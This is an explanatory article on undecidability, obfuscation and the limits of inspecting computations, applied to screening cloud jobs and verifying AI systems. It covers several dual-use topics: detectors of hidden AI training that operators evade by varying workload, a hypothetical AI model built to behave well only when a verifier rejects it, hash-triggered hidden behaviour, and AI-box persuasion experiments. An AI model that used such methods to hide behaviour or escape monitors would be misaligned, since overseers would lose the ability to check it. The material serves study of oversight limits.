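# Limits on inspecting what a program does: undecidability, obfuscation and encrypted computation

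## What would it mean to screen a computation by its content?

Screening a computation by its content means examining what the computation does to decide whether a computer may carry it out. Other criteria, such as who the customer is or how many chips a job will use, are easier to apply because a cloud company can check them without learning anything else about the job. To screen by content, a person or program has to inspect the job and judge whether it will do something forbidden. Mathematicians began studying judgments of this kind in the first half of the twentieth century, and cryptographers later studied the opposite problem of hiding what a program does. Both groups have proved limits on what any method of inspection can achieve.

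A screening regime is a set of rules and institutions that allow or forbid computations according to what they do. The inspector is the person or program that must judge a computation under such a regime. The operator is whoever runs the hardware used for someone else's computation. The operator is usually a cloud company, which may also be the inspector.

Most of the current demand for this kind of screening comes from people who work on AI governance. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that firms that rent out computing power should verify what their customers do with it and cut off those who break the rules, chiefly to stop anyone from training a very capable AI model without authorisation. Weapons design and cyberattacks are the other usual targets. Earlier work tried to catch covert cryptocurrency mining, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead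 Telemetry* (2026) extends that work to AI.

### Programs, inputs and functions

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow step by step, such as "take two numbers, add them, print the sum". Its input is whatever it receives when it starts, here the two numbers. The University of Washington's *Computational models, branching programs and circuits* first attempts to define a computation as a process with input-output behaviour. A function, which is a rule that assigns an output to each input, captures this behaviour mathematically. Addition, for example, assigns 51 to the pair 21 and 30. The function that a program computes is in effect a complete table of inputs and outputs, which leaves out everything that happens in between.

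Many different programs compute the same function. One adding program might work digit by digit, as children learn to do on paper. Another might start from the first number and count up by one as many times as the second number requires. The second is far slower, but its table of inputs and outputs is identical. According to East Carolina University's *Rice's Theorem*, two programs are equivalent if they stop on the same inputs and give the same output wherever they stop. The condition mentions stopping because some programs run forever on some inputs. The table is blank for those inputs, so a program that never stops on any input computes the function whose table is entirely blank.

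A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates, each of which takes in one or two bits and outputs one. An example from course notes at Kansas State University adds 21 and 30 as eight-bit words, 00010101 and 00011110. Starting from the right, the first two columns each give 1. The third adds 1 and 1, which gives 0 and carries 1. The fourth adds that carry to 0 and 1, and again gives 0 and carries 1. The fifth adds three 1s, which gives 1 and carries 1. The sixth has only the carry to add, so it gives 1, and the last two give 0. The result is 00110011, or 51. Each column uses the same five gates in the textbook design, so an eight-bit adder needs about forty. Unlike a program, a circuit accepts inputs of only one length and cannot loop, because signals pass through the gates once. Theorists therefore use circuits as the standard model of programs with bounded input length and running time.

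### One rule and four programs

Suppose a screening regime has only one rule, that no program may ever output a certain string of characters, D. The string might be the recipe for a toxin or a piece of attack code. Real rules are much vaguer, so they add disputes over interpretation to any difficulty this rule already has. We can test the rule about D on four programs.

Program A immediately prints D, whatever its input. Program B adds two numbers and prints the sum, which can never equal D because D contains letters.

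Program C takes no input. It goes through the even numbers in order, starting at 4, and looks for two primes that add up to each one. If it reaches an even number that is not the sum of two primes, it prints D and stops. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 100 is the sum of 3 and 97, and no one has proved or refuted this since, according to the blog Explaining Science (2019). Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi checked the even numbers up to 4 × 10^18 by computer and found no exception. Their check is still the largest, according to *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026). A copy of C that tested a billion even numbers a second would need about 63 years to get that far. C will eventually print D if the conjecture is false, and otherwise it will run forever without printing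 anything.

Program G hashes its input and compares the result with a fixed value in its code. If the two match, G prints D. Otherwise it prints 0. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, say 256 bits. Anyone can compute the hash from the input, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an input from the hash. The author of G can pick a password, hash it, and copy the hash into the code, so that the password itself appears nowhere in the program.

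### Properties of the text and properties of the function

A syntactic property is a property of a program's text. An example is "the code contains the string D", which is true of A, C and G as described but not of B. A semantic property is a property of the function the program computes, so equivalent programs either all have it or all lack it. "Outputs D on some input" is semantic, and so is the imagined regime's rule.

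Searching a program's code for a string D does not reliably show whether the program prints D. A program may contain D in a comment that the machine skips, and never print it. Or it may store D backwards and reverse it just before printing, so the search finds nothing.

Textbook examples mostly concern Turing machines, idealised computers whose "states" play roughly the part of lines of code. In Harvey Mudd College's *Rice's Theorem*, whether a machine accepts the string 00011 is a semantic property, while whether it has at least three states is not. The University of Padua's slides, *Rice's Theorem* (2024), give an example very close to the rule about D, in which having some fixed number as an output is a property of a program's behaviour and having a given number of instructions is a property of its text. An algorithm can usually answer syntactic questions, according to course notes from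 Queen's University, but there is generally no algorithm that answers semantic ones.

Some properties fit neither description. Hadzilacos (2024), in *Rice's Theorem*, sets apart properties of how a machine runs, such as whether it ever moves left when started on an empty tape. Running time, memory use and electricity consumption are also properties of this kind. The two adding programs above compute the same function, but on large numbers the one that counts upwards takes far longer and uses far more electricity. An inspector who measures these properties learns about the run and would have to infer the function from that, if it can be inferred at all.

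### Decidable and recognisable

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if some procedure, given any program, always stops with the right answer. For example, "Does this program have fewer than a hundred instructions?" is decidable because a procedure can count the instructions.

A question is recognisable if some procedure confirms the answer whenever it is yes, though it may run for ever when the answer is no. For example, "Does this program print D on this input?" is recognisable because we can run the program and watch for D. If D appears, the answer is yes. Until then, we cannot tell whether the program will never print D or just needs more time. According to lecture slides from another course at the University of Washington, a machine that recognises may reject by looping, while a machine that decides must halt on every input.

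The same trick extends to all inputs. The procedure runs the program for one step on the first possible input, then for two steps on each of the first two, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. If the program prints D on at least one input, the procedure will find it after finitely many rounds. Otherwise the procedure runs forever without ever establishing that the program never prints D.

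"Decidable" and "undecidable" describe a question about all programs together. The question about C alone is decidable, because the answer is either yes or no, and a machine that only prints the right word answers it correctly. Nobody knows which word that is. When a question is undecidable, no single procedure answers it correctly for every program, but some procedures can still answer it correctly for many programs.

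### Two ways to be wrong

An inspector can approve a forbidden program, as when it passes A, or refuse an allowed one, as when it stops B. The course notes *Rice's theorem* explain that static analysers, tools that examine code for mistakes without running it, have both faults in practice. They sometimes miss mistakes and sometimes report ones that are not there. An inspector can easily avoid the first fault by refusing every program, or the second by approving every program, so a claim about how well it works means little unless it gives both error rates.

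In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power consumption of a data centre and tried to tell AI training from inference, the running of models that are already trained. When the operator made no attempt to hide, their detector caught at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If a cluster ran 1,000 jobs and ten were forbidden training runs, a detector with those rates would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about ten of the 990 innocent jobs, so about half of its alarms would be wrong. This calculation requires both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which a single accuracy figure does not provide. For example, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) sorted power traces from one Nvidia H200 processor into training, inference and non-AI work with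 97% accuracy, but that figure alone does not show how the mistakes divide between missed training and false alarms.

Error rates also apply only to a particular population of jobs, and operators may change their jobs to evade detection. When the simulated operator varied the amount of work in each training step to an extreme degree, the detector of Kimpson and colleagues missed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, although over a whole day it still caught at least 87% of such runs. The theorems concern what an inspector can guarantee in the extreme case, when the author of the program may write anything. A detector's excellent error rates therefore do not contradict a proof that no detector is perfect.

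An inspector can also fail to reach any verdict, for example by watching C and waiting. In practice, a deadline turns this into one of the two errors. When time runs out, the regime either lets C through and risks D, or stops C and may have stopped a harmless piece of number theory.

### What an inspector may hold

How well an inspector can screen a computation depends on which of five things it has, and a regime may grant some of them without the others.

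- The code. Cryptographers call this white-box access. With the code of A in hand, an inspector sees the instruction to print D.
- The input data. For A they make no difference. For G they decide everything, since the same program prints D for someone who types the password and 0 for everyone else.
- The ability to run the program on inputs of the inspector's own choosing and see what comes out. An inspector who has this without the code has black-box access.
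- The outputs of the customer's actual run. These are worth more than they may seem. An inspector who reads each output before the customer does, and withholds D, enforces the rule without understanding the program at all.
- The author's cooperation. Authors can explain their code, write it in a style that is easy to check, or supply a certificate, which is evidence that lets a checker quickly confirm a stated property.

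An operator who holds none of the five can still learn something about a computation. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that the billing records and basic technical data compute providers have on customers' hardware use would probably be enough to tell what type of job is running and how much computing it has consumed. Power traces give similar information. But in their assessment, a provider would need direct access to code and data to answer questions closer to content, such as which data went into a model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test on it.

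The mathematical results differ in which of the inspector's resources they remove or make less useful. Encryption that allows computing on encrypted data hides the inputs and outputs from the operator, even if the code stays visible. Obfuscation, which scrambles a program into an equivalent one that is hard to understand, leaves the inspector with the code but makes it much less useful. The ability to run a program is of limited use because the inspector can try only a few of the possible inputs. How much the author's cooperation helps depends on whether a regime may refuse authors who withhold it, and on whether an author can prove compliance without revealing the program. Rice's theorem, the oldest of these results, applies even to an inspector who has the complete, readable code and can run it any number of times.

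## What does Rice's theorem prove about inspecting programs?

Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given semantic property, unless every program has the property or none does. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 dissertation at Syracuse University and published it in 1953. Some programs output D and others never do, so the theorem covers the imagined regime's rule, and no inspector can apply the rule to every program without error, even with unlimited time. The short proof shows that a perfect inspector could also solve a problem that Alan Turing had already shown to be unsolvable.

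### The halting problem

The halting problem is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 that no general procedure solves it for every program and input (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*). Turing's paper also showed that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol, which is very nearly the rule about D.

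The usual modern argument is by contradiction. A program is text, so a program can take any program as input, including itself. Suppose there is a program H that takes a program and an input, always stops, and correctly returns "stops" or "runs for ever" for that program on that input. Then we could write a program T that takes the text of a program p and does the following.

1. T runs H on p, with p's own text as the input.
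2. If H returns "stops", T goes into an endless loop.
3. If H returns "runs for ever", T stops.

When T is run on its own text, it either stops or runs for ever. If it stops, H must have returned "runs for ever" for this case, and if it runs for ever, H must have returned "stops". H is wrong either way. Everything in T apart from H is ordinary code, so no program like H can exist.

### Rice's proof, applied to the rule about D

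Suppose an inspector has a procedure V that takes the text of any program, always stops, and correctly answers whether the program outputs D on some input. Take any program p and any input x, and write a new program q that does this:

1. ignore whatever input q itself receives;
2. run p on x, and throw away anything p prints;
3. print D.

If p stops on x, then q gets to its last line and prints D, whatever its input. If p runs for ever on x, then q never gets past the second line and prints nothing. So q outputs D on some input exactly when p stops on x, and V's verdict on q answers the halting question about p. Nobody has to run q. Someone only has to write it, which means copying p and x into a template, and then give the text to V. V plus a little copying would therefore solve the halting problem, so V cannot exist. (Throwing away p's output matters. Otherwise p might print D and then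 loop, and q would output D although p never stops.)

The program q is an ordinary one that does some preparatory work before its last line, which prints D. An inspector can read that line but cannot tell, in general, whether the program ever reaches it.

Program C has the same structure, and its preparatory work is a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If V existed, a mathematician could run it on C, and the answer "yes" would refute the conjecture while "no" would prove it. Since V always stops, it would settle in finite time a question that has been open for nearly three centuries. Similar programs exist for many other open questions, such as whether any odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors. V would have to be able to settle all of them, even though it only checks a rule about one string of characters.

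The argument with q shows that no single procedure works for every program. C only shows that the inspector's job is hard, because someone may prove the conjecture next year, and any inspector who reads the proof could then approve C.

Proving the general theorem takes only a small change to the construction. Gabriele Röger's University of Basel lecture *Rice's theorem* states it for any set S of computable functions, including functions whose tables are blank for some inputs. If S is neither empty nor the set of all such functions, then no procedure decides whether a given program computes a function in S. The function whose table is entirely blank, written Ω, is either outside S or in it.

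Suppose Ω lies outside S. S is not empty, so some program b computes a function in S. We can build a program that takes an input y, runs p on x, discards the result, and then runs b on y. If p stops on x, the new program computes the same function as b, which belongs to S. If p never stops on x, the new program never returns an output, so it computes Ω, which lies outside S. A decider for S would therefore again decide halting.

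Suppose instead that Ω lies inside S. S does not contain every function, so we can choose a program b whose function lies outside S and build the new program as before. The new program's function belongs to S exactly when p runs forever on x. A decider for S would therefore still solve the halting problem, with its "yes" and "no" answers swapped.

According to Röger's lecture, some properties only look non-trivial. For example, "some machine with an even number of states computes this function" is true of every computable function, because anyone can add an unused state to a machine that has an odd number. Properties that really are non-trivial include whether a program always gives the same output, whether its output is always longer than its input, and whether it computes a particular function that its author promised. Because Rice's theorem covers the last of these, no tool can check every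 program against its specification. With a small additional argument, the theorem also covers practical questions about how a program runs, such as whether it can write past the end of the memory set aside for it or whether a user can insert database commands through an ordinary text field.

### An inspector can confirm violations but not compliance

"Outputs D on some input" is recognisable by the round-by-round search over all inputs, but "never outputs D" is not recognisable. If it were, an inspector could run the two recognising procedures side by side on any program. Every program either outputs D on some input or never does, so one of the procedures would always stop and give the inspector a correct answer. Rice's theorem rules that out.

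So any procedure that approves only compliant programs must leave some compliant programs unapproved, however long it runs. It must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, someone could add those to it as a list, and it would then approve every compliant program.

An inspector who finds a violation can show it to others by giving them the input that produces D, so that they can repeat the run. If an inspector runs a program for a year without seeing D, the record shows only that those inputs did not produce it, and the next input might still produce D.

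The Rice–Shapiro theorem gives a condition that every recognisable semantic property must meet. A finite part of a function's table keeps finitely many of the filled rows and leaves all the others blank. If a property is recognisable, then a function has it exactly when some finite part of its table has it. Every "yes" therefore rests on finitely many outputs, and no further outputs can reverse it. Intuitively, a procedure that confirms a property does so after finitely many steps, by which time it can have computed only finitely many of the program's outputs. The theorem shows that the condition holds even though the procedure can also read the code.

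One row containing D is enough to show that a program outputs D on some input. The property "never outputs D" is not recognisable. The blank table contains no D and is a finite part of every table, so if the property were recognisable, every program would have it, including A, which only prints D.

For some properties, an inspector can in general confirm neither that a program has the property nor that it lacks it. One example is "stops on every input". No finite part of a table has this property, because its other rows are blank and a blank row means running for ever on that input, so the property is not recognisable. Its opposite, "runs for ever on some input", holds of the blank table, so if it were recognisable it would hold of every program. Some programs stop on every input, so the opposite is not recognisable either.

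| Property | Can one procedure confirm every yes? | Can one procedure confirm every no? |
|---|---|---|
| Has fewer than a hundred instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs D on some input | Yes | No |
| Never outputs D | No | Yes |
| Stops on every input | No | No |
| Adds correctly on every input | No | No |

In the last row, a wrong sum is easy to expose, but a program that never answers one particular question is not, because an inspector cannot in general tell it from a program that is slow to answer. This affects what rules a regime can sensibly write. An inspector can at least prove violations of a prohibition such as "never print D", but generally cannot prove violations of a duty such as "always produce a log entry in the end" unless the rule also sets a deadline.

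The difficulty remains even if every program under inspection is known to stop, so long as inputs can be of any length. For the same p and x, we can write a program that receives a number n, runs p on x for n steps, and prints D if p has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. This program stops on every input, and it prints D on some input exactly when p stops on x. A method that could always tell whether an always-stopping program prints D on some input would therefore solve the halting problem. More generally, a theorem of Kreisel, Lacombe, Shoenfield and Tseitin shows that if a property of always-stopping programs is decidable, then finitely many of a program's outputs are enough to determine whether it has that property.

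### Computer viruses

In the 1980s, Fred Cohen applied similar reasoning to computer viruses. He defined a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. To show that no detector can decide for every program whether it is a virus, he described a program that runs the detector on the program's own text. If the detector returns "virus", the program does nothing. Otherwise it infects other programs, so the detector is wrong in either case.

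Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use the same construction against a verifier of AI models in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Their adversarial model contains a copy of the verifier. It behaves well if the verifier rejects it and misbehaves on at least one input if the verifier approves it. They point out that a program can get its own text by copying the part of memory where its code is stored.

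A program like Cohen's defeats only the detector it contains, and its author needs a copy of that detector. A company can make this much harder by running its detector on its own servers and never releasing it. The detector will still be wrong about some programs, since the proof using q does not require anyone to have seen the detector, but an attacker would have to find those programs by trial and error.

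Antivirus companies have worked within this limit for forty years. They search files for fragments of known viruses, which is a syntactic test, and watch running programs for suspicious behaviour. They accept that they will miss some viruses and raise some false alarms. Röger's lecture lists "Can this code do something harmful?" among the undecidable questions a virus scanner faces.

### What the theorem leaves possible

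An inspection regime can drop one of the theorem's conditions in several ways, and may then be able to judge programs well.

- It can write rules about the text of programs, such as a ban on any instruction to connect to the internet.
- It can write rules about what a program does within a fixed number of steps. To find out whether a program prints D on a given input within a thousand steps, run it for a thousand steps. This even works for all inputs at once, since in a thousand steps a program can read at most a thousand characters of its input, and there are only finitely many ways for an input to begin. Checking them all may take far too long, which is a separate problem.
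- It can judge particular programs. Anyone can see that A breaks the rule and B obeys it.
- It can admit only a restricted family of programs. If customers must write in a language that can print only digits, none of their programs will output D, and the inspector needs to look at nothing except the language. The family is infinite, and the rule is still decidable for all of it.
- It can use a sound checker, one that never approves a rule-breaking program but may reject compliant ones. Such a checker could approve programs in which every printing instruction prints a number, and turn away the rest, most of them harmless.

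Some non-semantic properties are also undecidable. Röger's lecture gives the example of whether a machine passes through all of its states on every input. This property is not semantic, because another machine with an extra, unused state can compute the same function, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it directly.

### Does the theorem make AI systems unverifiable?

Several writers have argued from these results that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe. In a 2021 journal article, Alfonseca and colleagues consider a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Their proof is the same as the one about q, with harm in place of D. A program runs p on x in isolation, so that p cannot hurt anybody, and then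 does something that harms humans. The program does harm exactly when p stops on x, so a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem.

The proof is correct, but its scope is limited. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, agrees that powerful AI cannot be confined, but he describes the result as holding "only for arbitrary programs". To apply it to a single superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues further assume that the machine can simulate any Turing machine, that its inputs include everything such a simulation could run, and that its language contains an explicit operation that harms humans.

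This assumption is partly justified. No general method can decide whether a fixed program that runs any code it receives will halt on a given input, because each input is in effect a new program to judge. An AI agent that writes and executes code on request looks much like such a program. But some questions about a machine remain decidable even if it can simulate any Turing machine. For example, we can know in advance that a machine that can carry out any computation but print only digits will never print the letter D. Harm can be ruled out in the same way if the machine cannot perform the harmful operation, which depends on who built it and how. The paper's definition of containment also requires a control strategy that never allows harm and never stops a harmless machine, so an inspector who stopped the machine in every doubtful case would prevent the harm but not meet the definition.

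Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, works for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, in applications such as train scheduling. They reject it for superintelligence because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change would need a general-purpose language and would take the state of the world as its input. That may be true, but it is a judgment about what useful machines will require, and computability theory neither supports nor contradicts it.

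One of their examples is the busy beaver, a Turing machine that writes at least as many symbols before stopping as any other machine that stops and has the same number of states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers for every number of states. In 2016 nobody knew the champion even among five-state machines, because researchers had not managed to analyze about forty of them. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state machine and confirmed that the record holder from 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was the champion. The participants wrote procedures that each dealt with one family of machines, and handled the few left over with individual proofs.

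Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude from Rice's theorem that we might be unable to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived. They apply the theorem to any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, which is too broad. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that "has n states" is non-trivial but decidable, because it is syntactic. Fox doubts that intelligence is a semantic property. If ChatGPT had taken a year over every reply, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good the replies were. If intelligence includes a limit on running time, as Fox conjectures, then it is not a semantic property and Rice's theorem does not show that it is undecidable. Fox makes a similar point about containment. A machine might write a secret in its memory and then erase it, so that anyone watching the memory would learn the secret even if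 the output revealed nothing.

Fox is right about what the theorem covers, but the gap this leaves in the published argument is easy to close. Given a machine b that counts as intelligent, a program p and an input x, we can build a machine that, on an input of length n, first runs p on x for n steps. If p has not stopped by then, the machine behaves like b. If p has stopped, the machine runs for 2ⁿ more steps before it answers. So if p never stops, the machine is b with a short delay, and if p does stop, the machine takes exponential time on every long input. A procedure that could always tell which machines are intelligent, under any definition that allows the short delay but not the long one, would therefore solve the halting problem. The published argument's conclusion probably still holds for arbitrary machines.

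Fox also expects containment to be undecidable, partly because of experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuaded three of five human gatekeepers to let him out. These experiments give some evidence of how well people resist persuasion, but they have no bearing on whether a procedure for identifying contained machines exists.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Verifying a program once may not be enough if the program can change. The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) bases much of its case against verification on this point. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can certify any one fixed, finite system, though perhaps only with an impossible amount of computation. But Gumbau Mezquita argues that such a certificate is too narrow to be useful for a general AI system.

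Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. The argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. The conclusion is correct for arbitrary specifications. But an inspector judges a particular machine or design, and a proof about one design may cover every size of machine it could run on. For example, a program written in a language that can print only digits will print only digits on any hardware.

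The argument about self-modification is more original. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as an update rule that turns each program into its next version, and proves that for suitable safety properties and update rules, no procedure can decide for every program whether the update leaves its status, safe or unsafe, unchanged. The paper concludes from this that no procedure can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next update, and that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose function has stopped changing.

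That conclusion does not follow from the proof, as the paper's own example shows. In the example, the safe programs are those that stop on every input, and the update rule changes a program so that it can stop only on the input 0. No updated program stops on every input, so updating a program known to be safe always makes it unsafe. The undecidable question is whether a program was safe before the update.

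Other update rules do make the question undecidable, even for programs known to be safe. For example, a program might store p and x without using them and always print 0, until an update makes it run p on x and then print D. The old version is compliant, but the new one is compliant only if p never stops on x. A system can, however, keep changing and still be certified permanently. If version k of a system prints the number k whatever its input, every version computes a different function and none ever prints D. A system can also be certified permanently if all its versions send their output through one filter that blocks D and no update can alter the filter. So whether the question is decidable depends on which updates the builders permit. Gumbau Mezquita comes close to granting this when discussing safeguards such as filters and programs that carry proofs of their own safety, which the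 paper treats as necessary sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness.

Gumbau Mezquita also rejects having one AI system supervise another. A supervisor able to audit any general system would have to be general itself, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This argument again assumes that the supervisor must be able to judge the full behaviour of any system it audits.

### Systems built to stop

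Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can verify arbitrary AI systems, so they argue that developers should restrict which systems they build. They propose starting with a finite set of models that provably have the desired property and combining them using a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way also has the property, and infinitely many can be built.

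Melo and colleagues' simplest example is an ordinary neural network, which always stops because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, so an inspector could in principle try them all. They do not expect anyone to do this for a large network, and instead propose adding a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns yes or no. The system runs the judge on each output and replaces the output with a harmless dummy answer if the judge returns no. For the regime's rule, the judge would compare each output with D, and the system would output 0 if they matched. The combined system would never output D, even if nobody understood the network inside it.

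Loops can undo this. A language model generates text one piece at a time until it produces an end marker. It may never do so, so developers cap the number of pieces. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs its own cap. Melo and colleagues want every such system to reach, after a limited number of steps, a final state that it cannot leave. They suggest having only about 32 final states, so that specialists can examine each one. They acknowledge that limiting running time reduces what the system can do.

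Melo and colleagues also claim that once a system is sure to stop, its other non-trivial properties become decidable. This is true for inputs of a fixed length, which they assume in their example, but false in general. The program that runs p for n steps, which always stops, is a counterexample. An agent that reads files or web pages of any size would need a cap on its input as well as on its running time. A judge that looks at one output at a time will also miss an agent that prints half of D in one step and the other half in the next. Melo and colleagues come close to this point when they note that their judge covers only a single output of the model. They also admit that the judge itself is the main difficulty in practice. A judge for D only has to compare two strings, but nobody knows how to write one for harm to humans.

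In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites Alfonseca and colleagues and a newer undecidability proof by Agarwal to argue that general guarantees that an AI system will behave as people intend are unattainable in open-ended use. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Whether a system restricted enough to verify can still do the work people want from it remains disputed.

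An AI developer can choose a system design that is easy to verify. A cloud company has less control over the programs it runs, because its customers choose what to submit, and a customer who wants to get D past the inspector can submit something like q. The inspector must therefore handle arbitrary programs unless the regime also limits what customers may submit.

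## Does the difficulty go away because real computers are finite?

Rice's theorem is about programs with unlimited memory and time. Real computers have neither, so a natural objection is that the theorem does not apply to them.

The objection is correct. A computer's state is the complete contents of its memory and registers at one moment, and if no data arrives from outside, each state determines the next. A machine with N possible states that runs for more than N steps must have been in some state twice, and it then repeats the same loop forever. An inspector can therefore run any program until it either stops or repeats a state. If it has not printed D by then, it never will. To detect a repeat without keeping a list of past states, the inspector can run two copies of the program, one at twice the speed of the other, and wait until both are in the same state at the same time. If data can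 arrive during the run, the inspector marks every state that some input could lead to, until no new ones turn up.

The trouble is the size of N. One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so a machine with that much memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 states. That number has 2.4 billion digits, compared with about 81 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. A program can run for an impractically long time with far less memory. A loop that counts upwards in a 100-bit register goes through about 1.3 × 10^30 values before it repeats, which would take about 40,000 years at 10^18 steps a second.

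Program C, which searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, cannot search for ever on such a machine, because the even numbers eventually become too large to store in its memory. A finite search would therefore determine whether C prints D on this computer. That search would have to continue to numbers with hundreds of millions of digits, but the largest check so far stopped at a number with 19 digits.

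Gumbau Mezquita classifies checking one fixed finite system as PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Nearly all researchers expect such problems to take enormous amounts of time in the worst case, though nobody has proved it.

### Predicting a run without doing it

If a regime allows only programs that finish within t steps, the inspector can run each one for t steps to see what it does. The remaining question is whether there is a quicker way to find out.

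The difficulty does not go away in general. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers with more time can solve problems that computers with less time cannot. The argument is the one used for the halting problem, with a time limit added. Suppose a procedure F takes a program p, an input x and a number t, and always correctly reports whether p stops on x within t steps. Suppose also that F needs at most t/2 steps whenever t is large compared with p and x. Fix a very large t and write a program W that takes the text of a program p and does the following.

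1. W runs F on p, with p's own text as the input and t as the limit.
2. If F returns "stops in time", W goes into an endless loop.
3. If F returns "does not stop in time", W stops.

When W runs on its own text, F finishes after at most t/2 steps, and the rest of W takes only a few more. If F returns "does not stop in time", W stops well before step t. If F returns "stops in time", W never stops, so F is wrong in both cases. A procedure that needed only a thousandth of t steps would fail for the same reason.

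The question F was supposed to answer is called bounded halting. A short question can take very long to settle, because writing "a billion" as a limit takes only ten digits. Any problem solvable in exponential time becomes a bounded halting question once you write down a program that solves it and the program's time limit, so theorists call bounded halting complete for exponential time. A method that settled every such question in time that grew only modestly with the question's length would do the same for all those problems. The time hierarchy theorem rules that out without relying on any unproved assumption.

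Many individual programs do have shortcuts. For example, a compiler can work out that a loop which adds 1 a billion times adds a billion, without running it. The theorem also limits only prediction, so it doesn't stop an inspector from watching a program run and withholding its outputs if necessary. Doing a full trial run of every job first roughly doubles the computing required. The theorem matters most when a program has to be approved before it runs, for example because it will control equipment or be sent to other people's machines.

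### Checking every input at once

A rehearsal tests only one of the inputs that the rule about D covers. Suppose that inputs have n bits and that the program stops within t steps. We can then turn the program into a circuit by making one copy of the machine's logic for each step and wiring each copy to the next. We add gates that compare the output with D bit by bit, and a last gate that outputs 1 if every bit matches and 0 otherwise. Asking whether any input makes the program print D is now the same as asking whether any input makes this circuit output 1, which is the circuit satisfiability problem.

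Anyone who knows such an input can prove it by running the circuit once. NP is the class of problems where every yes answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. P is the class of problems with fast methods, meaning methods whose running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the input's length. Circuit satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Such a method therefore exists if and only if P = NP. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

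*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) treats circuit satisfiability as the counterpart of the halting problem for bounded computation. It also describes others' counterparts of Rice's theorem. Borchert and Stephan considered properties that depend only on how many inputs make a circuit output 1, and showed that every non-trivial one is hard to decide in a related sense. Later work strengthened this to NP-hardness.

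If an inspector can only run the circuit, any method, including one that picks inputs at random, provably needs about 2^n runs in the worst case, and a quantum computer provably needs about 2^(n/2). According to Impagliazzo and colleagues, nobody has proved a comparable bound for an inspector who can see the gates, and whether seeing them helps in general is the subject of an open conjecture, the black-box hypothesis.

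Suppose program G, which prints D if the hash of its input matches a stored value, accepts only 128-bit inputs, and its author chooses the password at random. There are 2^128 possible passwords, about 3.4 × 10^38. An inspector who tried 10^18 of them a second would need about 10^13 years to try them all, several hundred times the age of the universe. That speed is generous, since the largest supercomputers do roughly that many arithmetic operations a second and a hash takes many operations. At the same speed, trying every 64-bit password would take under 20 seconds and every 80-bit password two weeks, so the author can make the search impractical by choosing a longer password, which adds almost no computation to G.

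The inspector can read G, see the line that prints D, and become suspicious. But suppose a second version stores 256 random bits instead of the hash of a password. The chance that some 128-bit input hashes to that value is about 1 in 2^128, so this version almost certainly never prints D. The two programs differ only in the stored value, which looks random in both, and nobody knows a practical way to tell which program breaks the rule. Obfuscation can also hide that there is a trigger at all.

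### What is proved and what is conjectured

P ≠ NP, often cited as the reason inspection is hard, would help an evader very little on its own. It would mean that no polynomial-time method works for every circuit, but G in particular could still be easy to inspect, and there could still be methods that take more than polynomial time but are much faster than trying all 2^n inputs. The Exponential-Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture, states that satisfiability problems take time exponential in the number of variables.

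An evader also needs a way to make hard circuits whose triggering input the evader already knows, and hard circuits could exist without anyone being able to do this. A hash function that nobody can invert provides a way. People believe today's hash functions are of this kind because years of attacks have failed. If they are right, then P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether P ≠ NP would imply that such functions exist.

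| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Every question about a machine with finite memory is decidable | Proved |
| No procedure always predicts t steps of a program in t/2 steps | Proved |
| An inspector who can only run a circuit needs about 2^n runs in the worst case | Proved |
| No fast method settles every circuit from its gates | Equivalent to P ≠ NP |
| Satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case | Exponential-Time Hypothesis |
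| Nobody can find G's password much faster than by guessing | Assumption about the particular hash function |

### Solvers that settle large cases

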